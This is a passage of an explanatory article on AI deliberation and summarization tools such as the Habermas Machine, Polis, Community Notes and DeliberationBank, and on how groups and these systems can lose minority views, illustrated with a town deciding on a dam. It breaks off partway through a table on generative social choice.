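# AI Deliberation Tools That Preserve Minority Views

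## What can a group lose when it reaches agreement?

AI deliberation tools help a group of people reason together. Most run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They summarize what participants write and draft statements for the group to consider, which is useful when there are more contributions than one chairperson could follow. Many search for common ground, meaning statements that most participants will accept. Others look for positions that few participants hold, state each one at its strongest, and keep it on record after the group has decided.

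The case for preserving minority views rests on a claim much older than AI, that groups tend to lose some of what their members know or believe as they move toward agreement. A minority view is a position that few members of a group hold. It becomes dissent when someone who holds it voices it against the position the group is moving toward, but many minority views never become dissent. Consensus is general acceptance of one position, even if some members don't believe it.

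### Values, facts and probabilities

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a dam. One family objects because the reservoir would cover its ancestors' graves. An engineer remembers an old survey that found a geological fault under the site. A hydrologist has seen the same data as her colleagues but thinks the dam is far more likely to fail than they do. All of them are in the minority, but they need different things from the group.

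The family holds a value that few others share. No measurement could refute it, and even a long discussion may not persuade anyone else to adopt it. The group can protect it by stating it accurately, in terms the family would accept, and noting who holds it, so that the people who decide know what they are overriding. The engineer has a fact that few people know, and the group can protect it by spreading it rather than filing it as "the engineer's perspective." Once everyone has heard about the survey and checked it, the minority view should disappear, either because the whole town now accepts it or because someone has shown that the survey was wrong.

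The hydrologist's view is a probability far from the others. Spreading it settles little, since her colleagues already know her number and don't believe it. A respectful paragraph in an appendix doesn't do much either, because a probability only affects a decision if somebody puts it into the calculation. It has to survive as a number, with its reasoning attached, until the town decides. (In practice the categories mix. An outlying probability often rests on a fact that the others lack, and someone who calls a risk "too high" may be reporting how bad the outcome would be, so it is worth asking which it is.)

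Suppose a panel of ten experts estimates the probability of some catastrophe within ten years. Nine say 0.1% and one says 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, found a similar gap among 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The organizers chose people for their disagreement, so the project doesn't measure how often a panel splits nine to one, but it shows that informed people can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

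### Conformity

Conformity means changing a stated view to match the majority without being given a good reason. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic demonstration. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real subject among six to eight other young men and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who compare such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never did.

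In interviews afterwards, some who yielded said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong. Some had not wanted to spoil the results. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Many suspected that the majority was just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

The variations matter more for the design of deliberation tools than the headline figure does. Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents, up to 15, made little further difference. One truthful partner cut subjects' errors to a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch planted a dissenter who always picked the worst line, which was further off than the majority's choice. So a visible dissenter can help a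 group even when wrong, because other people then find it easier to report what they see. But when the partner joined the majority midway, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. Conformity also fell when subjects wrote their answers down while the others spoke.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25%, so Asch's 36.8% is on the high side. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, objects to the usual account of the experiment because roughly 68% of the answers under pressure were independent (Asch's figure implies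 about 63%). The objection is fair, but a group that loses a third of its correct minority reports still loses a lot, particularly if only one member was in a position to make the report.

A harder problem in applying the result to forecasting is that Asch's subjects could see the right answer, and a forecaster can't. If nine competent colleagues think a risk is tiny, their view is evidence, and an expert who moves toward them may be learning from it. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment, with only 90 participants, in which paying people for accuracy made them conform less on easy identification tasks and more on difficult ones, where they were less sure of the answer. An observer can't tell whether a lone expert who drops her estimate from 20% to 1% heard a good argument or got tired of being the only dissenter. Convergence, the movement of stated views toward one another, is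 therefore poor evidence that a group has found the truth.

### Facts that never come up

Groups also lose information even when no one feels pressure. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read all of these points, 83% of the groups chose A.

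In other groups the experimenters dealt out the same facts unevenly. In one version each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each person, while B's good points went to everybody and B's bad points were scattered. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile: the group as a whole has what it needs to see that A is best, and no member does. The students knew that their colleagues might have facts they lacked, and they only had to compare notes. Across the two versions with scattered facts, 18% of groups chose A. In the version just described, discussion raised support for B from 61% of members to 75%. ("Best" here means best supported by all the facts available, since a choice of this kind has no provably correct answer.)

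Stasser and Titus explain the result as a sampling problem. Members mention only some of what they know, and a fact that all four know has four chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 0.3 probability of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up with probability $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%, compared with 30% for a fact only one member knows. Members also tend to bring up facts that favor the option they already prefer. After discussion, the students in the uneven groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had known beforehand.

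In this experiment, 25 groups began with three members favoring one candidate and one member favoring another, and the lone member's candidate never won. Some of those lone members backed a weaker candidate, so their groups were right to reject it. But every group that chose candidate A when the facts were scattered among its members had, by chance, started with at least two members who favored A.

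In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three picked the winner of a teaching award. Members talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Groups may do better when they think the question has a provable answer, an idea behind *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, in which students tried to solve a murder mystery. That would be little help to a panel on rare catastrophes, which has no such answer to find.

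### Copying earlier speakers

A group of honest, rational people can also lose information. In an information cascade, people who act in sequence find it sensible to ignore their private information and copy those before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a queue of people who must each adopt or reject some course of action. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability $p$, somewhat above one half, and sees what earlier people chose but not their hints.

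Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob goes second and makes the same choice if his hint agrees with it. If his hint disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and in the model he follows his own hint. Both choices therefore reveal the hints behind them. If both people adopt, Carol knows of two hints in favor and has at most one against, so she adopts whatever her own hint is. The next person learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their hints cancel and the process starts again with Carol.

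The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

When each hint is right 60% of the time, the queue settles on the right choice about 69% of the time and on the wrong one nearly a third of the time. On average, fewer than four people act on their own hint before a cascade begins. If the people in a long enough queue shared their hints, they would almost certainly choose correctly.

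When people answer in turn, how much information the group loses depends on which answers they can give. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that on a continuous scale, where any small change in belief changes the answer, each person's answer reveals their private hint and the cascade never starts. An organizer who asks ten experts in turn "is this risk serious, yes or no?" could therefore set off a cascade that asking for a probability would mostly avoid. Cutting the scale short can bring the problem back, since a form whose top box is "1% or more" hides the difference between 2% and 20%.

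Real people seem to copy each other less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their subjects' choices much better than rational updating did. That is good news for dissent, and it means the cascade model describes what can go wrong when people speak in sequence more than it measures how often it does.

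The remedies differ too. Anonymity should help against embarrassment but does nothing about a cascade, in which nobody is embarrassed. Collecting estimates before anyone speaks would prevent the cascade but would not bring out facts scattered among members. Stasser and Titus had every student record a private preference before the discussion, and most groups with scattered facts still missed the best candidate.

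### Where a warning disappears

In the ten-member panel, the 20% estimate can be lost at four points. The lone expert may never voice it. If she does, the minutes may record only that the panel considers the risk very low. Her number may appear in the report's table of individual estimates while the summary and the cost calculation use 0.1%. Or officials may weigh her estimate properly and conclude that a precaution is worth the cost, but not fund it.

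A tool that fixes one of these problems doesn't fix the others. An archive of dissenting opinions won't contain the views of an expert who kept quiet, and an anonymous survey won't help if its analyst reports only the middle answer. Relying on memory instead of a written record is risky even for facts that everyone has seen. In Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups, members recalled fewer of the winning candidate's bad points after the discussion than before it. At the last point, defining a loss takes some care, because a group that weighs a warning and finds it unconvincing has done its job.

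### Why unlikely catastrophes are different

Suppose the panel is advising on a precaution that costs 1 and would avert a catastrophic loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the catastrophe, so the precaution is worth buying when that probability exceeds 1%. This precaution threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts.

Nine members give estimates of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, while the lone member's estimate of 20% is twenty times the threshold. If the panel gives her estimate a weight $w$ and splits the remaining weight among the others, the combined figure passes 1% once $w$ is above about 4.5%, which is less than half of an equal 10% share. A plain average gives 2.1% and the median is 0.1%, so whether the panel recommends the precaution can depend on the choice of formula alone.

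The lone estimate matters so much here because the loss is very large compared with the cost of preventing it. Most group decisions aren't like this. If the precaution cost 50, the threshold would be 50%, and even giving full weight to an estimate of 20% would not reach it. But when the loss is so much larger than the cost of prevention, dropping a minority view is a substantive decision, even if it looks like a minor simplification.

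Waiting to see who was right doesn't help much either. The nine put the probability of a decade without a catastrophe at 99.9%, and the lone expert put it at 80%. Such a decade would therefore favor the majority's estimate by only about 1.25 to 1. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence comes too late to be useful.

### What agreement is good for

Agreement can still be worthwhile despite these losses. A town has to decide whether to build the dam. Asch called consensus an indispensable condition of life in society, but added that it is productive only when each person contributes independently. Discussion can also improve a group's judgment. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the facts, support for the best candidate rose from 67% of members before discussion to 85% after.

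Most outliers are also wrong, at least when the people who disagree with them have thought for themselves. Suppose the right estimate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, and each expert independently picks the right one 60% of the time. If nine experts pick 0.1% and one picks 20%, the lone expert has about a 4% chance of being right. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances of being right, is roughly 0.85%. This is just under the threshold, so the panel can reasonably decline the precaution. Now suppose that only three of the nine formed their own view and the other six copied them. The lone expert's chance of being right rises to about 31% and the combined risk to about 6%, which makes the precaution well worth taking. The votes are the same in both cases, so a panel that records only the votes can't tell which case it is in.

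Acting on every lone warning would also be expensive. If a group hears 100 such warnings, and each calls for a $1 precaution that would prevent a $100 loss, acting on all of them costs $100. The group breaks even if one of the 100 disasters would otherwise have happened. If disasters that a lone member rates at 20% likely happen only once in 200 cases, the group spends twice what the protection is worth.

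## How do AI systems that look for common ground treat minority positions?

Three systems have strongly influenced how software looks for common ground. The Habermas Machine writes a statement on behalf of a small group, Polis maps how clusters of voters respond to short statements, and Community Notes selects which corrections appear under posts on the social network X. Each gives minorities something a simple majority vote wouldn't. To see how much, suppose that in the town with the dam there really is a fault under the site, but only the dam's opponents, a fifth of the town, believe it.

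### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced an AI mediator, a system that reads participants' opinions and writes statements meant to be acceptable to the group. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

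Up to five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements based on all the paragraphs. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects one statement. In the main experiments, it repeated this process several times, and the participants ranked the resulting statements themselves. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the winner, the models produced revised statements in the same way, and the participants ranked those too. Each question took about 15 minutes.

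The elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other head to head wins. Sometimes none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates each chain of victories by its weakest victory and picks the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back to it. Near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all of them.

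Every ballot counts equally, so a minority's ballots can change the result only when the majority is divided. If three of five members rank the same statement first, it beats each rival by at least three to two, however the other two vote. When the majority agrees, the minority can influence the result only earlier, through the opinions and critiques that the first model uses to draft candidate statements.

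Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the population's demographics. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a cash incentive, but they weren't professionals. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

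To measure minority influence more directly, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. They then calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would match the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned toward the majority, so the minority had more to criticize, and the revision incorporated its criticisms.

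Members' own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. About 77% of rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29–32% of those rounds and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge.

It is hard to say whether participants' views changed through learning or conformity. They wrote in private, so they did not face the embarrassment that Asch's subjects did, and those who saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to shift toward the majority. But in two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had started with. Their original paragraphs are therefore worth keeping as a record of what they believed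 independently.

### What the weight of 0.36 leaves out

A text's place on a line from "no" to "yes" shows which way it leans but not which facts it contains. A statement about the dam could lean a third of the way toward the opponents without mentioning the fault.

An example in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen. The paper describes the machine's predecessor, which also drafted candidate statements and predicted how much each person would agree with them. In the example, which was chosen at random, three people discussed lowering speed limits. Two were broadly content with the current limits. The third wanted lower ones, and argued that they would cut pollution, save fuel and reduce deaths on the road. The system's statement described current limits as appropriate, and proposed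 stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel and pollution. Although the statement reads as a reasonable compromise, it left out the dissenter's proposal and her claim about deaths, and kept her other two reasons only as topics for public education.

Bakker and colleagues also generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the group. The people left out agreed with those statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, which is good evidence that the system responds to the particular people whose opinions it receives. But the excluded members rated the statements' quality about as highly as everyone else did. A reviewer who checks whether a statement is well written will therefore probably not notice that it omits someone's opinion, and only the person omitted is in a good position to object.

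The Habermas Machine also cannot check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. The system also gives no extra weight to an opinion for being well informed. The report of a fault enters as one sentence in one paragraph, and it stays in if the people who doubt it are expected to rank a statement containing it highly. They would probably rank a statement promising "appropriate safety checks" higher.

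On the ten-member panel, giving each view proportional weight would in principle be enough, since a plain average of the members' estimates is above the precaution threshold. But the machine produces prose, and a sentence like "the panel considers the risk low, though some members are more concerned" can't be used in a cost calculation. The experiments also never tested a minority that small, since even one dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group.

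### Polis

Polis handles much larger groups and doesn't merge their views into one text. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to each other. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, without any information about their party or background. The best-known user is vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan.

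To find statements that appeal across these groups, Polis calculates what its developers call group-informed consensus. For a statement $s$, let $N_g$ be the number of people in group $g$ who voted on it and $A_g$ the number who agreed. The score multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$C(s)=\prod_g \frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)}$$

The added 1 and 2 start every group's rate at one half, so a couple of early votes can't push the score to an extreme. Because the formula multiplies the groups' rates, a low rate in any one group lowers the whole score. This is a form of bridging, which means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree instead of by total approval.

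Suppose that 80 supporters of the dam and 20 opponents vote on three statements.

| Statement | Supporters who agree (of 80) | Opponents who agree (of 20) | Total approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam now | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.13 |
| Publish all the safety data | 64 | 15 | 79% | 0.58 |
| The fault makes the site unsafe | 4 | 19 | 23% | 0.06 |

The first two statements are almost equally popular, but their scores differ sharply. This does protect the 20 opponents, because the other 80 can't present their own program as the town's common ground. But the protection works as a veto, which the majority also has. The warning about the fault ranks last, below even the statement the opponents hate.

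A very small minority also has little power to block a statement. If the software treated the lone expert on the ten-member panel as her own group, the statement "the risk is below 1%" would score $\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{1}{3}$, or about 0.30, with the other nine members in favor. A group of 20 who all rejected a statement would contribute a factor of $\frac{1}{22}$, compared with her $\frac{1}{3}$. She might not even get her own group, since the software may place one unusual voter in the nearest cluster.

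Polis records the disagreement in a map that shows each group and the statements that set it apart, so a town official who looked at the opponents' cluster would find the warning there. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that less-supported and divisive views still become less visible, because the platform highlights statements that gain support across groups. How much this matters depends on whether officials read the map or the list of agreed statements.

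Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to help far more people deliberate, and cite Polis as a platform that already clusters opinions in real time. But they say that clustering opinions while preserving minority perspectives is demanding, partly because language models' training data and summaries both tend to underrepresent those perspectives.

### Community Notes

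On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (scored 1, 0.5 and 0). A note appears to ordinary users only if it does well among raters who tend to disagree. X's published documentation gives the core model, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

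Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ adjusts for how generous the rater is. The software infers $f_u$, the rater's position on a spectrum of opinion, from that person's other ratings, while $f_n$ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of the spectrum. The note's general helpfulness, $i_n$, is what remains after accounting for these other terms. The software fits all these values together and penalizes large ones, more heavily for $i_n$ than for $f_n$. The standard threshold in the documentation is an $i_n$ of 0.40, although X also runs variants of the model and applies further checks.

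Suppose someone adds a note about the fault to a post praising the dam. Every opponent of the dam rates the note helpful, and every supporter rates it not helpful. If the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and opponents sit at $+1$ on the spectrum and supporters at $-1$, then, ignoring the penalties, the ratings fit exactly when $i_n=0.2$ and $f_n=0.5$, because $0.3+0.2+0.5=1$ and $0.3+0.2-0.5=0$. An $i_n$ of 0.2 is below the threshold, so most users never see the note.

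Bringing in more opponents to rate the note wouldn't help, because the same values would still fit even if they cast nine ratings in ten. This makes the system hard for a well-organized camp to capture. But the equation doesn't include whether a note is true, so the system would stop a sound warning about a fault just as effectively as a false rumor if the same people believed both.

A warning can still pass if it persuades some of the other side. In this example, the note passes once 40% of the dam's supporters rate it helpful. A note about the old survey might reach that threshold, because anyone can look the survey up. A note giving the hydrologist's unusually high estimate of the chance that the dam will fail is much less likely to, because her colleagues have already seen her data and aren't convinced. Bridging therefore works better for minority views that rest on a checkable fact than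 for outlying probabilities. It does even less for the family with the graves, who don't expect to persuade anyone.

### Does aiming for agreement remove real conflict?

Critics have mainly targeted the Habermas Machine, and they object to its goal. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the system risks becoming "not a deliberation tool, but a consensus machine." It may find wording that everyone can accept without addressing the underlying tensions. He also worries that people will examine AI-written statements less closely because they assume the statements are neutral.

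Some critics add that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured around the goal of consensus. Wichers goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. She concludes that democracy's job is to manage such conflicts openly. In her view, building a system to maximize agreement settles a political question before anyone takes part, and such a system will systematically underweight dissent. She points out that the researchers also chose the agenda by having a language model generate the questions and then removing those likely to provoke offensive comments.

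If "underweight" means giving a minority less than its share, the one direct measurement contradicts Wichers, because the revised statements gave minorities more. But that measurement can't establish whether a statement still shows what people disagree about. In the speed-limit case, the statement gave the dissenter's concerns a fair amount of space, but the reader still couldn't tell that anyone had wanted lower limits. Critics are right to worry about that, especially when a statement goes to officials who never see the original opinions. Bakker and colleagues themselves warned that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous.

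In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the designers reply that common ground can be a description of the dispute rather than a shared opinion. Such a description might be "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y," which a later vote or negotiation could take up. A town would be much better off with a statement like that, provided it identified the specific disagreement. The machine can write one, and people may well endorse a fair account of their disagreement. But the statement still has to win the election within the procedure, and nothing in the procedure rewards keeping the disagreement specific.

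### Can the voting rule protect minorities?

The designers' other reply is that the rule for combining preferences is adjustable. In principle, an organizer could set it to amplify minority voices, and everyone could inspect the setting. Bakker and colleagues had already tried something close to this in 2022. Their system predicted each person's agreement $u_i$ with a candidate and combined the $n$ predictions with the formula

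$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much weight low scores get, with a separate version of the formula for $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the plain average, often called the utilitarian rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the lowest score counts for more, until only the unhappiest member matters. This matches the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging arrangements by how they treat the worst off. Suppose four members would rate a statement 7 and the fifth would rate it 2, while all five would rate an alternative 5. The utilitarian rule picks the first statement because its average is higher (6 versus 5), while the Rawlsian rule picks the alternative because its lowest score is higher (5 versus 2).

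When the researchers compared the rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. They suggest that the utilitarian version was already producing statements that dissenters could accept. Another possibility is that the 16 candidates were too alike for the choice of rule to matter, since no rule can select a statement that mentions the fault if none of the candidates does. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its candidates diverse.

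A rule that raises the lowest rating may also fail to preserve the dissenter's view. It steers the group away from statements the dissenter can't stand, and the easiest way to do that is often to be vague. The lone expert on the panel might rate "further research would be valuable" a 5, even though it leaves out her 20%.

The problem could get worse as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues note that a system optimized for endorsement might give very large groups short, bland statements. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Now suppose that 100 residents know about the fault and sit one to a table. Each is outnumbered nine to one, and the later stages receive only what the tables agreed on. If the same 100 people filled ten tables of their own, ten statements would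 carry the warning. An auditor could find where it was lost, since the proposal lets participants inspect the statements at every level, but somebody would have to look. (Other methods publish several statements and guarantee one to every sufficiently large group.)

### The systems of 2026

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its results come from an early version of the technology. Newer systems have changed the procedure as well as the model. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a training tool in which a user drafts a policy and sees its predicted support among 90 people who gave recorded interviews. The user can click on an opponent, hear that person's reasons in their own voice, and then revise the policy. In a preliminary test with 44 students, those who could hear the reasons wrote statements that acknowledged more viewpoints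 than those who saw only the levels of support. Students in both groups competed for the most support, with a $50 bonus for the winners. Hearing opponents' reasons therefore seems to help even when the goal is agreement, though the study is small.

In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), AI agents do most of the deliberating. Each user's agent interviews them, stores what it learns, and joins discussions on their behalf. Agents can add a candidate statement when an important position seems to be missing, which a minority might welcome. Every agent ranks the candidates, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

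The researchers compared the platform's method with nine other ways of writing a single group statement, using ten of the platform's deliberations and two AI models as judges. The judges rated the platform's method the most representative, but its winning statements lacked specifics, scoring 2.2 out of 5 for concreteness from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Replacing the Schulze method with a different way of tallying the same rankings changed little. Two of the other methods deliberately favored distinctive minority positions or the most disagreeable statement available. Both did badly, beating a simple AI summary on representativeness in at most 23% of clear-cut comparisons. The evidence is thin, since the judges often differed widely and no humans rated the statements, but it suggests that a minority position makes a poor group statement and that a tool meant to preserve minority positions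 should publish them separately.

Delegating to AI agents also weakens the minority's input. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, and in one discussion 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through Habermolt's own agents ever did. In the Habermas Machine, minorities gained their extra weight when participants wrote critiques. Habermolt has no separate critique step, so a user who disagrees has to edit the agent's work.

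## Do AI summaries of public comments leave out small groups?

Unlike a statement written to win approval, a summary of public comments should show officials what people said, including things that most other people would reject. In a large consultation, officials can't read every comment, so they may never see a view that the summary omits. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) points out that standard measures of summary quality don't capture this kind of unfairness.

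### The DeliberationBank study

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of how well language models summarize public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from US residents, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the rest were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

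Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary reflected that opinion, which the researchers call representativeness. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether policymakers should use it, and compared it with a second summary. The researchers named the whole collection DeliberationBank and used it to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. The model takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

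DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. Each model summarized between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, and the judge compared every summary with every opinion that had gone into it. GPT-5 Mini had the best overall average, at 0.62, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the worst, at 0.55. Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then leveled off. The order of the comments made no consistent difference in a check on two models. (An abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* on a Stanford website lists input order as a source of bias, but the paper's own analysis doesn't support that.)

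### How large is the gap?

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on the tariff question and 1,000 on the AI question, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of people who said yes than of everyone else. The gap in representativeness reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also looked for outliers without relying on what people thought of their own views. They used software to group the opinions by stance or topic and pick out those unusually far in meaning from their nearest neighbors. Across all ten questions, these outliers scored about 0.036 lower than other opinions, with gaps of about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

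The judge's 0-to-1 scale covers eight rating points because the researchers stretched the original scale to fit in the comparisons. A gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6.

That difference is modest, but an average can hide a serious omission. The average difference would be the same if every outlier scored 0.036 lower, or if one in ten scored 0.36 lower and the rest lost nothing. The town with the dam could accept a summary that was slightly vague about every unusual comment, but it would be much worse off with one that covered most of them well and left out the comment about the fault.

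The two definitions also pick out mostly different people. Fewer than 10% of those who met either definition met both. One person who felt in the minority wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and needed more data, which many others had also said. Another person made the very unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. The engineer who remembers the old survey could easily be in the same position, since people don't always realize they are the only one who knows a fact. A tool that asks participants to flag their own dissent would miss some of the comments that most need protecting.

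It isn't clear that better models will fix this. All 18 models showed the outlier gap, which ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 even though the models varied enormously in size. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers asked for an overall summary without telling the models to look for minority views. More careful instructions might shrink the gap.

A comment's content, as well as its popularity, may affect whether a summary includes it. *DOCKET* (2026) compared feedback that language models wrote on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. This evidence is indirect because the models were writing comments, not summarizing them. But a summarizer with the same tendency might keep a complaint about the length of the consultation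 and drop a farmer's account of cracks in the ground.

### How far to trust the automated judge

DeliberationJudge's representativeness scores correlate at 0.47 with people's own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose chatbots did worse. On two questions outside its training, about phones in schools and flexible work, the judge's correlation fell to 0.20. Comments about a town's dam would also be outside its training, so its scores for a summary of them would match people's ratings less closely.

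Averaging over thousands of scores cancels out random mistakes, so a judge this noisy can still detect a small gap. But if the judge has trouble recognizing unusual opinions that a summary does mention, averaging won't remove those systematic mistakes, and they will account for some of the gap.

Even a fair summary should produce some gap. If it gives each view space in proportion to its popularity, it will cover common views more fully than rare ones. *WARP* (2026), on using AI to answer questions about a population's opinions, includes a test in which an AI judge must mark an answer as misleading if it gives equal weight to a 10% minority and a 70% majority. That is reasonable when the reader wants to know how common each view is, but it is a poor rule for reports of a dangerous fault, because the danger is the same whether one person reports it or 500 do.

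### Guaranteeing a statement to each large group

Asking a model to be fair does not guarantee that it will be. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. The procedure produces a slate of $k$ statements to represent $n$ people, and the statements can contradict one another. Roughly, any group of at least $n/k$ people who share a view is entitled to one of the statements.

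Fish and colleagues call the exact guarantee balanced justified representation. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ measure how well statement $\alpha$ captures person $i$'s view. A slate meets the guarantee if there is a way to assign each person $i$ to one statement on it, $\omega(i)$, with equal numbers per statement (up to rounding), so that no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\vartheta$ satisfy all three of these conditions:

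$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\vartheta \ \text{ for all } i\in S,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\vartheta \ \text{ for all } i\in S$$

This requirement fails if a group big enough to deserve a statement can name one that all its members would rate at or above some level, while each of them rates the statement they have below that level. The group can name any statement a person could write, even if nobody submitted it.

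As in the Habermas Machine, a language model drafts statements and predicts how each person would rate them. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure first looks for the statement and group of 20 people that make the lowest rating within the group as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the result always meets the guarantee if the model does both tasks perfectly.

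Suppose 100 residents of the town fall into the groups below and rate statements from 0 to 6. Each resident gives a statement a 6 if it expresses their own group's view and a 0 if it expresses another group's.

| Group | People | What the slate gives them | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want the dam | 60 | Three statements in favor of it | 6 |
| Believe the fault makes the site unsafe | 20 | One statement about the fault | 6 |
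| Want to keep the valley for farming | 19 | "The town should study the site further" | 3 |
| Hydrologist with a very high estimate of the risk | 1 | The same statement as the farmers | 3 |

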